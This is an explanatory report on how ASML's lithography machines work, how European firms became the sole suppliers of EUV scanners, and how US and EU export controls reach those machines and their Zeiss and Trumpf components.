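# European chipmaking machines and the bargaining over export controls

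## How chips are printed and how machine exports are controlled

A few European firms make the machines that every producer of the most advanced computer chips needs. The main one is ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, which buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. Since 2018 the governments of the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and China have bargained over who may buy these machines. The growth of artificial intelligence, which runs on advanced chips, has made the outcome more important.

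### From wafer to chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring between them. Chip factories, or fabs, make many copies at once on a wafer, a silicon disc that in modern plants is 300 mm wide. They build upwards in layers; Raaijmakers (2021), a Dutch technology journalist, gives sixty as a plausible number. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes seven steps for each layer:

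1. A machine deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. Another coats the film with photoresist, a layer that reacts to light.
3. A scanner projects the pattern of the layer onto the photoresist. This step is lithography, the printing of a circuit pattern with light.
4. The fab bakes and develops the wafer, which fixes the pattern in the photoresist.
5. Reactive gases etch away the excess material and leave the pattern behind.
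6. For some layers, a beam of ions bombards the wafer to adjust its electrical properties.
7. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist.

Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. Lithography is the only step that handles each chip on the wafer individually, so it is the only one in which the fab can correct errors chip by chip.

The scanner works from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer at four times its final size. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto one small field of the wafer, at most 26 by 33 mm on ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, and the machine then moves to the next field. According to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*, it exposes almost 100 fields per wafer and can process 275 wafers an hour. During each exposure the mask slides through a narrow slit of light while the wafer slides the opposite way underneath, much as a photocopier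 scans a page. Sensors measure the wafer's position about 20,000 times a second, with an error smaller than a silicon atom. A competitor would have to match this speed as well as the fineness of the image, because a fab's revenue depends on how many good wafers it makes per day.

### How fine a scanner can print

The smallest feature that a scanner can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

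CD = k1 × wavelength / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest feature. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how much light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, including the photoresist and the software that corrects the image in advance, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25. Printing finer features therefore requires shorter-wavelength light, optics with a higher NA, or a k1 closer to that limit.

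Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines combine 193 nm light with a film of water between lens and wafer. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water raises it to 1.35 on the best machines, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. Dividing 193 nm by 1.35 gives 143 nm, and multiplying by the k1 limit of 0.25 gives 35.7 nm, the finest such a machine can print in a single exposure. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* reaches 38 nm, which implies a k1 of about 0.266 and leaves almost no room for improvement.

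EUV, or extreme ultraviolet, machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists an aperture of 0.33 and a resolution of 13 nm for the standard type. Dividing 13.5 by 0.33 gives 40.9 nm, and a k1 of 0.318 brings that to 13 nm. The aperture is only a quarter of an immersion machine's, but the wavelength is fourteen times shorter, so the resolution is finer. The newest type, high-NA EUV, uses the same light with an aperture of 0.55. Dividing 13.5 by 0.55 gives 24.5 nm, and a k1 of 0.326 brings that to 8 nm. ASML claims that its *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, a high-NA machine, prints features 1.7 times smaller than standard EUV can print in one exposure and fits 2.9 times (1.7 squared) as many transistors in the same area.

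| Machine type | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Wavelength / NA (nm) | k1 implied | Finest single exposure (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV (one example) | 248 | 0.80 | 310 | 0.355 | 110 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 143 | 0.266 | 38 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 40.9 | 0.318 | 13 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 24.5 | 0.326 | 8 |

The first row shows ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860M*, a dry DUV machine. Dry DUV machines have air instead of water under the lens and use light of 193, 248 or 365 nm. They print the coarser layers at lower cost.

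These figures do not match the industry's names for its production processes. "7 nm" and "3 nm" are labels for generations, or nodes, and no longer refer to the width of anything on the chip, so a machine with a resolution of 13 nm can be used for a 3 nm process.

A modern fab prints the most intricate layers with EUV, the next most demanding with immersion DUV, and the rest with dry machines. Even in the 3 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, most patterning steps run on immersion machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Export controls that deny a fab EUV take away its easiest way to print the finest layers, but without immersion machines it could not make advanced chips at all, and would also lose many older products. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. A recent standard model costs roughly $180 million and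 a high-NA model about $380 million. ASML expects high-NA to enter volume production in 2027.

### Multiple patterning and overlay

The 38 nm limit applies to a single exposure. Chipmakers get below it by multiple patterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures. For example, to make 19 nm lines separated by 19 nm gaps, a fab can print every second line in a first exposure, etch it, and then print the missing lines in a second. Each exposure stays within the immersion machine's limit.

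A variant, self-aligned double patterning, needs only one exposure for the lines. The fab prints a line, deposits a thin film on both sides, removes the line and uses the two remaining strips of film as the pattern for etching. Repeating the process turns each printed line into four. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow*, an older trade-press article, immersion lithography needs double patterning at the 16 and 14 nm nodes and quadruple patterning at 7 nm.

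All this depends on overlay, the precision with which one printed layer lines up with another. In the example above, a second exposure that lands 3 nm too far to the right leaves alternating gaps of 22 and 16 nm instead of 19 nm everywhere. Between layers, poor overlay shrinks the area where features touch. Bart Paarhuis of ASML told Raaijmakers that less contact means more electrical resistance, and so a slower chip that uses more energy. If the error is large enough, the chip fails. Self-aligned methods avoid some of these errors because the film sets the position of the lines, but the fab still has to cut those lines to length with further exposures that must land accurately.

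ASML measures overlay in more than one way. For dedicated chuck overlay, the same scanner prints 49 marks in one field, prints the next layer on top, and compares the positions. Matched-machine overlay compares layers from two different machines and is normally worse. According to Raaijmakers, dedicated chuck overlay fell from 3 nm on the 2010 immersion model to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i and 1 nm on the NXT:2050i. The leading immersion machines use the same light and aperture, so resolution does not distinguish old models from new ones. Export controls therefore sort them by overlay, which is a fair proxy for how well a machine can do multiple patterning.

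Multiple patterning raises costs, slows production and lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Each additional exposure needs its own mask, scanner time and usually another round of etching. Tom's Hardware reports that a 7 nm process can take up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV. Hypothetically, if each step spoiled half a per cent of the chips, independently of the others, about 96 per cent would survive nine steps and 84 per cent would survive 34. Real losses vary with the maturity of the process and can be much larger.

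There is some dispute about how far this reasoning goes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV*, Chris Mack of the software firm Fractilia said that manufacturers push single patterning as far as they can because double patterning is too expensive. Kevin Lucas of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, said in the same article that one very fine EUV exposure may need more than twice as much light as an easier one, and may then cost more than two easier ones. TSMC has made a similar calculation and plans to use standard EUV with multiple patterning, and no high-NA machines, for its next two generations. Lacking a machine therefore does not always prevent a chipmaker from producing chips at a given node. It may instead make each good chip more expensive and slower to produce, which a buyer with enough state support may accept.

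AI chips depend especially on the finest layers. An AI processor does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, so its output grows with the number of transistors, and smaller transistors also use less energy per operation. The scanner's field limits an ordinary chip to 858 square millimetres, so designers need a denser process to fit more transistors into that area. ASML notes that AI also needs far more memory than conventional computing. Makers of DRAM, the working memory of computers, have begun to use EUV on more of their layers.

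### Licences and who issues them

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular customer abroad. When a government "controls" an item, exporters must apply for a licence, which officials may grant, grant with conditions or refuse. The same control can be a formality or close to a ban, depending on how officials treat applications.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export control system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. Controls on products depend on the first two. If a type of machine is on the control list and the destination requires a licence, the exporter must apply for one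 regardless of the customer. Controls on buyers depend on the recipient or the intended use, and can cover items that would otherwise need no licence. The main control of this kind is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that can receive US-regulated goods only if the exporter has a licence.

A countrywide control requires a licence for sales to every buyer in a country. US rules on chipmaking equipment include both countrywide controls and controls that apply only to certain buyers. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, one rule covers any delivery of the more sensitive machines to Macau or to a group of countries that includes China. A second rule, for other equipment, applies only if the seller knows that the buyer is a specially marked company on the Entity List or a site that makes advanced-node chips, meaning chips from the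 finest production processes as US rules define them.

Controls on named buyers spare companies that make simple chips for cars, and the exporter loses fewer sales than under a countrywide control. But they depend on the seller knowing what a customer does inside its plant. An immersion machine can do single exposures for ordinary chips and multiple patterning for advanced ones, so officials cannot infer the use from the model, and a company can shift production from one site to another. A countrywide control removes most of that problem but also restricts harmless customers.

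Controls can also cover servicing, meaning repair, spare parts, calibration, software updates and technical help for installed machines. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past thirty years are still in use, so restricting servicing can matter as much as restricting new sales. If BIS imposes a licence requirement on a product after it is sold, any later software keys, the codes that unlock or renew its use, also need a licence.

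An EU regulation sets common rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) binds every member state directly. National authorities decide on individual licence applications, so ASML applies to the Dutch government. The list has traditionally followed international bodies in which one objection can block an addition. The November 2025 update also included items that those bodies could not agree on unanimously but that EU member states endorsed, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The update added immersion DUV machines, but this changed little for ASML because its machines of this type already needed a Dutch licence.

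### How US law applies to foreign machines

American export law is extraterritorial, so it can apply to a sale between two foreign companies. BIS decides whether an item falls under its regulations, and a licence from another government does not release the exporter from them. A company exporting a Dutch machine to China may therefore need permission from both the Dutch and American governments. Most foreign-made goods that fall under US law do so through one of two rules.

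Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under US export law if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value for most destinations, including China, or more than 10 per cent for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. For example, if a Dutch firm sells a Chinese fab a €10 million inspection machine containing €3 million of American parts that BIS controls for China, the share is 30 per cent and US law applies. If the firm replaces €1 million of those parts with Japanese ones, the share falls to 20 per cent and the rule no longer covers the sale.

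BIS has set the threshold at zero for some products, including certain lithography equipment for making advanced-node chips. Any controlled US content brings this equipment under US export rules, unless the country exporting it has put it on its own control list. An allied government can therefore keep the export decision for itself by adopting a similar control.

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends US export law to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment, even if they have no US content. Suppose a German firm builds a wafer-cleaning machine entirely from European parts, but tests each machine before delivery on an instrument built with American technology. BIS counts testing equipment that is essential to production as a major component of a plant, so the cleaning machine may fall under US law. For the rule to apply, the machine and the technology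 behind the instrument must be of kinds that BIS has specified, and the rule must cover the destination or buyer. Even then, the sale might not need a licence.

For chipmaking equipment, the rule also applies if the machine contains a chip from a plant that uses the specified US technology, even if the plant is in Taiwan. Almost any modern machine contains chips, and few chip plants operate without American tools, so the rule potentially covers most of the world's chipmaking equipment. An exporter can avoid the de minimis rule by changing suppliers, but this rule is much harder to avoid.

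### Leverage

Leverage is the ability to get concessions because the other side would lose more than you if talks failed. It often comes from a chokepoint, a product or part that few suppliers make and that buyers cannot soon replace. EUV machines are the clearest example, but a chokepoint gives leverage only to a party that can bear the consequences of using it. If the Dutch government refuses a licence, a Chinese fab loses a machine and ASML loses the sale, and China can respond by withholding something else, such as the rare earths in the magnets that ASML's machines need. The United States may have leverage over the Netherlands through the FDPR even though it makes no EUV machines. A buyer with a stock of machines and spare parts can hold out for longer, and a customer who fears being cut off has a reason to pay for a substitute, even a poor one.

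## How European firms became the only source of the most advanced machines, 1984–2018

ASML entered lithography in 1984, behind established American and Japanese makers. By 2018 it was the only company that sold EUV machines, although much of the early research had taken place in Japan and the United States.

### A small firm with a bought-in lens

ASML opened on 1 April 1984 as ASM Lithography, a joint venture of the electronics group Philips and ASM International, a much smaller Dutch maker of chip equipment. According to van Duijn (2024) in *ASML's founding story*, its task was to sell the PAS 2000, a stepper that Philips had developed. A stepper is an older type of scanner that exposes a whole field at once. Philips was reluctant to take on such a small partner, but Arthur del Prado, the head of ASM International, won Philips over by courting the Dutch government, as van Duijn describes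 in *How the conception of ASML took some convincing*.

The PAS 2000 moved its parts with hydraulics and was clumsy to use. Steef Wittekoek, ASML's first chief scientist, led the team that turned it into the faster and more accurate PAS 2500 (Hofman, 2016, *Three leaders in ASML history who made a difference*). Zeiss supplied the lenses, and by 2016 it had worked with ASML for more than thirty years. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese camera makers that led the market, made their own lenses. ASML left the lenses, the most difficult part, to Zeiss and concentrated on combining parts into a machine, as it later did with EUV.

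ASML was still a minor supplier in the late 1990s. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for the US Congress, put Nikon's share of the world stepper market at 50 per cent, Canon's at 29 and ASML's at 10. All the American makers together had less than 10 per cent.

### The American consortium

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early EUV images to a sceptical audience in 1986. Researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories took up similar work, which at the national laboratories was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so a machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Few people in the industry expected this to become practical soon.

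In the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy cut its funding for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography research. Intel, the American processor maker, paid to keep the research teams together, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre. In 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD set up the EUV LLC, a private company that contracted with three of the department's laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia. The members promised $250 million over three years, which covered all the laboratories' costs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). The programme ran for six years, and Micron, IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon joined it.

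The arrangement was a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory may accept a company's money and grant it rights to the resulting inventions, but may not pay the company. Schacht and McLoughlin report that, under the department's terms for such agreements, laboratories had to prefer partners that would manufacture substantially in the United States, the government kept a permanent free licence to use the inventions for its own purposes, and the results fell under existing export controls.

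The EUV LLC also needed an equipment maker to turn its results into a product, and the choice caused a political dispute. Arthur Zafiropoulo, president of the American firm Ultratech Stepper, warned that giving the work to a foreign company would begin to destroy the American lithography business. Energy Secretary Federico Peña answered that all companies could obtain licences on equal terms, but that any foreign one would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the forerunner of BIS, said the change of technology gave the United States a chance to regain leadership. The consortium's defenders replied that companies paying the full cost were entitled to the best supplier they could find. In *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*, a trade-newsletter commentary, Dunn predicted that the chipmakers would get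 their way and that their least risky choice would be a Japanese or Dutch supplier.

In January 1998 the consortium was negotiating licences with several equipment makers, including Nikon. The US government would not allow it to license a Japanese supplier, and the talks with Nikon failed. American chipmakers had lost their world lead to Japanese competitors in the 1980s, and Nikon and Canon together already held 79 per cent of the stepper market. Giving Nikon research results from government laboratories looked like strengthening the strongest competitor.

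ASML was the acceptable foreigner. Intel pressed for its admission to speed up the work, over objections from officials who feared that a non-American company would walk off with research that taxpayers had paid for. ASML signed in June 1999, as Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported. According to VerWey, it made three promises in return:

- to build a factory in the United States comparable in scale to its Dutch one;
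- to buy 55 per cent of the components of its future commercial EUV machines from American suppliers;
- to share the results of EUCLIDES, the European EUV programme that it ran with Zeiss and the British firm Oxford Instruments.

The European Commission gave EUCLIDES $8.68 million, according to Photonics Online's *European Group to Focus on UV Lithography*. That was about one twenty-ninth of what the American consortium, the EUV LLC, had promised its laboratories. The EUV LLC solved many of the problems it had set out to solve and built a complete prototype, the engineering test stand. As a licensee, ASML could draw on this work.

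### Buying the American competitor

In October 2000 ASML agreed to buy Silicon Valley Group (SVG), a Californian company that had the world's fourth-largest lithography business and had long supplied Intel. VerWey reports that Intel favoured the sale because it did not trust SVG to deliver an EUV machine on its own.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that examines foreign takeovers for security risks, focused on Tinsley Laboratories, an SVG subsidiary that polished lenses and mirrors and did a limited amount of defence work. ASML and SVG withdrew their application in January 2001 to gain time and filed it again in February. In March the committee opened a 45-day investigation, and in April the case went to the President, who had 15 days to decide. On 3 May the companies announced a settlement. Under the terms described in ASML's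 *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval to proceed* (2001), ASML would spend six months exploring options for Tinsley, including a good-faith effort to sell it. If no sale followed, ASML would have to run Tinsley under restrictions set by the committee.

ASML completed the purchase later that month. Press reports put the price at $1.6 billion in May and $1.2 billion in December; ASML paid in its own shares, so the value of the deal changed with its share price. In December ASML sold Tinsley to SSG Precision Optronics, an American maker of optics for space and defence, but kept the polishing work for chip machines. Tinsley had sales of about $12 million that year.

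The conditions show that American officials then regarded defence optics as more sensitive than lithography machines. The officials protected a small workshop that polished optics for defence but let the country's last supplier of leading-edge lithography machines pass into foreign ownership. The purchase made ASML the largest lithography company in the world, ahead of Nikon and Canon, and brought it Intel's business and a large factory in Wilton, Connecticut.

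### Water instead of 157 nm light

ASML first planned to follow its 193 nm machines with ones using 157 nm light, rather than EUV or immersion. ASML (2000) announced in July 2000 that nine chipmakers, including AMD, Motorola and TSMC, had joined its 157 nm programme, which aimed to deliver machines by 2003. Nikon and Canon had similar plans. The shorter wavelength required lenses of calcium fluoride crystal, which were hard to make at the necessary quality, and a light path free of oxygen, which absorbs 157 nm light.

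In 2002 Burn-Jeng Lin, a lithography specialist at TSMC, argued that a 193 nm machine with a film of water under its lens would do better than a 157 nm machine. By the Rayleigh criterion, the smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture. That ratio cannot fall below 157 nm on a 157 nm machine without water, but it reaches 143 nm on a 193 nm immersion machine. Immersion therefore prints finer features and lets fabs keep much of their existing laser and photoresist technology. Water could not be used in 157 nm machines because it absorbs light of that wavelength.

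ASML built a prototype immersion scanner in 2003, the year Intel dropped 157 nm from its plans. Its TWINSCAN scanners, introduced shortly before, were suited to immersion because they carry two wafers at once and measure one while exposing the other, so the slow measuring step can take place away from the water. Nikon also switched to immersion and sold its own machines, but ASML won most of the orders. Canon never established an immersion machine in volume production and fell back on simpler equipment, losing its place at the leading edge before EUV was ready.

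Chipmakers had expected to need a new technology by about 2005, but immersion and multiple patterning postponed the need for EUV while its costs kept rising. In 2005 speakers at a leading lithography conference predicted that EUV would fail. To keep developing it, a company needed enough income from other machines to pay for years of research without sales, and ASML had that income from immersion.

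### How the last competitors left

Nikon and Canon had also spent heavily on methods that failed. Canon backed X-ray lithography and ended that research in 2001. Nikon backed a system that projected the pattern with electrons, but it proved too slow and Nikon gave it up in 2005. ASML had backed a very similar system through a joint venture with the American equipment maker Applied Materials, but closed the venture in early 2001, judging that EUV would serve more generations of chips. An American industry task force had ranked EUV only fourth among the candidate methods in 1997, so ASML's early exit from electron projection reflected some judgement and perhaps some luck.

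Japan's EUV effort started early and had public support. Ten chipmakers and two equipment makers took part in a national EUV programme that began in 1998, and in 2002 firms including Nikon and Canon formed another association with the industry ministry's backing. By 2003 the trade press was already describing Japan's effort as catching up. ASML shipped prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006, and Nikon reported in 2007 that its first two machines would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. Canon abandoned EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

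In 2001 manufacturers quoted a price of $15–20 million per machine. The pre-production machine that ASML shipped to Samsung in 2010 cost about $120 million, six to eight times as much. Only a handful of chipmakers could afford such equipment, and each would buy only a few machines at first, so a second supplier would have had to recover similar development costs from part of a small market.

### Customers pay, and ASML buys its suppliers

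Even ASML needed help. In July 2012 it invited its largest customers to buy shares and contribute to research, and three accepted.

| Customer | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares (€ million) | Pledged for research over five years (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | 2,513 | 829 |
| TSMC | 5% | 838 | 276 |
| Samsung | 3% | 503 | 276 |
| Total | 23% | 3,854 | 1,381 |

Only the €1.38 billion in research pledges added to ASML's development budget, because the company returned all the proceeds of the share sale to its other shareholders. Accounts of this episode often treat the whole sum as money for EUV, but even the pledges also covered work on machines for larger, 450 mm wafers, which the industry never adopted. The stakes did not give the chipmakers control. Dutch foundations held the shares on behalf of Intel and Samsung, and the shares carried no vote except in exceptional circumstances.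 The programme mattered partly as a signal, since three of the most important buyers now had a financial interest in ASML's success.

The largest remaining problem was the light source, which was still too weak for mass production. It makes EUV light by firing a laser at tiny drops of tin. Its developer, Cymer in San Diego, had fallen behind schedule. In October 2012 ASML (2012) agreed to buy Cymer for €1.95 billion, or about $2.5 billion, to speed up the work. Cymer's shareholders received $20 in cash and 1.1502 ASML shares for each share they held. The US Justice Department, CFIUS and competition authorities in Taiwan, Germany, Israel, Japan and South Korea approved the deal. Cymer also supplied lasers to other scanner makers, and ASML undertook to run Cymer's commercial sales and service as an independent unit. The purchase closed on 30 May 2013. Engineers in San Diego, working with lasers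 from Trumpf, then raised the power to a level fabs could use.

Zeiss was the other supplier that ASML could not replace. ASML (2016) agreed in November 2016 to pay €1 billion for 24.9 per cent of Carl Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, and to contribute about €760 million to its research and investment over six years. The money was for the larger mirrors of high-NA EUV. The stake was just below the quarter of the votes that would let a shareholder block major decisions under German company law. The purchase needed approval from the German and South Korean competition authorities and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, and all three had given it by June 2017. The Chinese ministry still had a say in the structure of the EUV industry at that point, although no Chinese company made critical parts for EUV machines.

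ASML shipped its first production EUV machine in 2013. Samsung and TSMC brought the first products made with the technology to market in 2019.

### Why only one supplier remained

The history supports two explanations, which account for different parts of the outcome. The first is that EUV was too difficult and expensive for the market to support more than one supplier. Nikon's experience is good evidence of this. It had a long record in lithography, money from its government's programme and working prototypes, but it still left EUV development in 2011. ASML, by then the market leader, asked its customers for research money a year later.

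The other explanation is American policy. The US government kept Nikon out of the EUV LLC, admitted ASML and then allowed ASML to buy SVG. The consortium's former head, whom VerWey quotes, wrote that the ban on licensing Japanese suppliers had prevented strong competition in EUV. He was well placed to judge, but he was also defending a programme that had wanted a wider choice of suppliers. Nikon therefore had no access to the consortium's inventions or to the engineers of three laboratories while the basic problems were being solved. It was not completely cut off, since Japanese and American researchers exchanged results, and in 2003 Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep it working on EUV.

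The American firms Ultratech and SVG had the political support that Nikon lacked, and US policy was meant to favour them, but neither produced an EUV machine, so access to the research was not enough. VerWey concludes that policy had little or no effect on the technology's progress after about 2006, and that ASML owed its monopoly mainly to Intel, which argued for ASML's admission, supported its purchase of SVG and chose it over Japanese firms.

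Cost and difficulty probably explain why so few suppliers could survive, while American decisions help explain why the survivor was Dutch. If Nikon had received a licence in 1999, there might have been two suppliers for some years, or the one that remained might have been Japanese, but several suppliers would have been much less likely. US officials were trying to keep public research from helping Japan, not to create a Dutch monopoly, and ASML, with a tenth of the market, did not seem to be a threat.

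### What stayed under American law

Because of the 1999 bargain and the later purchases, important parts of the Dutch EUV machine are developed or made in the United States. Cymer's engineers in San Diego develop the light source, and the Wilton factory builds the top module, which holds and moves the mask. Anything these sites ship to Veldhoven is a US export, so BIS can require a licence for it. Using that power fully would hurt the United States too, because it would stop deliveries to Intel, TSMC and Samsung as well as to China.

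The research agreement itself gives the American government less control over ASML. The government's free licence lets it use the inventions, but not decide where ASML sells its machines. Patents last twenty years from filing, and the consortium closed in 2004, so most of its patents have expired. The government's lasting influence came from the technology and production that ASML kept in America.

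The promise to buy 55 per cent of components from American suppliers does not prove that any later machine had enough US content to fall under American export rules, although VerWey argues that it guaranteed this. The promise concerned machines that did not yet exist, and it covered ordinary American components, which do not count under the de minimis rule. A $120 million machine going to China would cross the rule's threshold only if its controlled American parts were worth more than $30 million.

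The US foreign direct product rule sets no minimum share of American content, and ASML's operations in San Diego and Wilton, Connecticut, make it hard for the company to do without American technology. However, the US Bureau of Industry and Security did not write the version of the rule for chipmaking equipment until the 2020s.

The US can restrict spare parts more easily than complete machines, because the threshold for American content doesn't apply to them. A replacement part made in San Diego and shipped separately remains under US export law wherever it goes. If BIS controls that part for China, a Chinese fab cannot legally receive it without a US licence.

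## Which firms supply the machines and whom they depend on

ASML's American sites supply only part of an EUV machine. Other suppliers provide parts along the path that light takes through the machine.

### From tin droplet to wafer

The machine makes its 13.5 nm light from plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, because no lamp or ordinary laser gives enough light at that wavelength for a fab. A generator melts tin and shoots 50,000 droplets a second, each about 25 micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber. Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, develops the generator and the chamber.

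A carbon dioxide laser from Trumpf hits each droplet with a weak pulse that flattens it into a disc. Microseconds later, a much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma at roughly 220,000 °C, which gives off EUV light. Trumpf, a family-owned machine builder in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart, builds the laser as a chain of amplifiers that strengthen a small pulse about 10,000 times. The finished unit weighs about 17 tonnes, has more than 450,000 parts and produces an average output of around 30 kilowatts. The light sources in the first mass-production machines converted less than 1 per cent of that output, about 250 watts, into usable EUV light.

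The tin plasma in an EUV machine emits light in all directions. The collector, a bowl-shaped mirror made by Zeiss, gathers part of this light and sends it into the scanner. Hydrogen flows over the collector to carry off stray tin, but the mirror's surface still degrades. The fab has to replace the collector from time to time, so it still depends on Zeiss after it has bought its EUV machines.

The light next reaches the illuminator, a group of Zeiss mirrors that spreads it evenly over a narrow slit. It then strikes the mask, which in an EUV machine is a mirror with a light-absorbing pattern. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all the blank plates for these masks, and chipmakers or specialist mask shops add the pattern. Zeiss also makes the last six mirrors, the projection optics, which cast the image onto the wafer. ASML itself builds the moving table under the wafer, and its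 Berlin factory supplies the clamps that hold the wafer flat. VDL, an industrial group in Eindhoven, builds the equipment that carries wafers in and out.

### The light budget

A single polished surface reflects hardly any EUV light, so Zeiss coats its mirrors with forty or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light. These reflections reinforce one another if light that goes one pair deeper travels one wavelength further, down and back. Each pair must therefore be half a wavelength thick, or 13.5 / 2 = 6.75 nm (slightly more in practice, because the layers bend the light). Even a very good coating reflects only about 70 per cent of the light.

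With three mirrors in the illuminator, the light makes about eleven reflections between plasma and wafer:

| Stage | Maker | Reflections | Light left after the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Zeiss (Germany) | 1 | 70% |
| Illuminator | Zeiss | 3 | 24% |
| Mask | Blank from Hoya or AGC (Japan) | 1 | 17% |
| Projection optics | Zeiss | 6 | 2% |

If each reflection keeps 70% of the light, eleven reflections leave 1.98% of it. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source. Source power is measured after the collector, so ten reflections remain and about 28 watts would reach the wafer, before subtracting what the dark parts of the mask absorb.

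Small differences in mirror quality also multiply with each reflection. If a competitor's mirrors reflected 65 per cent of the light instead of 70, 0.9 per cent would reach the wafer, less than half as much as with the better mirrors. The competitor would need a source more than twice as powerful to print as many wafers an hour, and ASML took years to bring its own source up to a usable level.

### Why the optics are the hardest part to copy

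For the same effect on the image, the surface of an EUV mirror must be about fifty times as accurate as that of a lens for 193 nm light. Light travels to a mirror and back, so a bump of height h changes the length of its path by 2h. On a lens, the same bump replaces air with glass, which changes the optical path by about 0.56h. The EUV wavelength is also about fourteen times shorter, which makes the combined factor 2 / 0.56 × 14.3 = 51.

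Zeiss polishes these mirrors to within about 0.05 nm, less than the width of an atom. On a mirror enlarged to the size of Germany, the bumps would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. The layers on top must have the right thickness across the whole curved surface. Slightly thicker layers reflect a slightly different wavelength, and part of the light is then lost at the next mirror.

Zeiss must also measure errors this small before it can correct them. It measures the larger mirrors of high-NA machines in a vacuum chamber of 5 by 10 metres that weighs more than 150 tonnes and has over 100,000 parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Each of these mirrors weighs several hundred kilograms and takes months to machine. The complete high-NA projection optics have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tonnes, roughly seven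 times as much as the standard EUV version. A newcomer could not buy such a chamber and would have to develop one along with the mirrors.

High-NA also shows roughly how long such work takes under good conditions. ASML and Zeiss already had a working EUV design, a settled supply chain and paying customers, and ASML's chief executive still put the effort at almost ten years. In July 2026 Intel began shipping high-volume logic chips made on these machines, somewhat earlier than ASML had expected.

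The laser and the tin source are also difficult to make, but other companies have come closer to matching them. Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of lithography lasers, developed its own tin-droplet source with carbon dioxide lasers from Mitsubishi Electric, but the source never reached volume production. Nikon came closest to developing alternative optics, for prototypes it later abandoned.

### ASML and Zeiss

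Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors, under an exclusive arrangement. ASML depends on Zeiss for its immersion and dry lithography machines as well as its EUV machines. ASML states in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of machines ASML can build. It warns that if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce for a long period, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

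Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, and ASML's list runs from cyberattacks to damage during sea freight. The warning about Zeiss deserves more weight because ASML has put a lot of money into the problem. At the end of 2025, Zeiss SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion in loans, and ASML had paid it a further €1.19 billion in advance to secure deliveries, Tom's Hardware reports. The loans for buildings and equipment have been interest-free since May 2025, and Zeiss repays them over seven or fifteen years in instalments that vary with its revenue. Customers rarely finance a supplier on these terms unless they have no alternative supplier.

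Zeiss would also find it very hard to do without ASML. ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods from Zeiss SMT and its subsidiaries in 2025, while Zeiss SMT's revenue for the year to September 2025 was €5.06 billion. The two periods differ by three months, but ASML probably accounts for well over four fifths of Zeiss SMT's sales. ASML also holds a minority stake in Zeiss SMT. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the parent company, so an outside investor cannot buy control on the stock market.

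ASML and its German suppliers are therefore unlikely to break off business deliberately for commercial reasons. A fire, a shortage of skilled staff or a government order is a more realistic threat to supply. The German government has no routine way to block deliveries to ASML, because most dual-use goods move between EU countries without an export licence. But it can control what German firms send directly to customers outside the EU.

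### The effort to raise output in 2026

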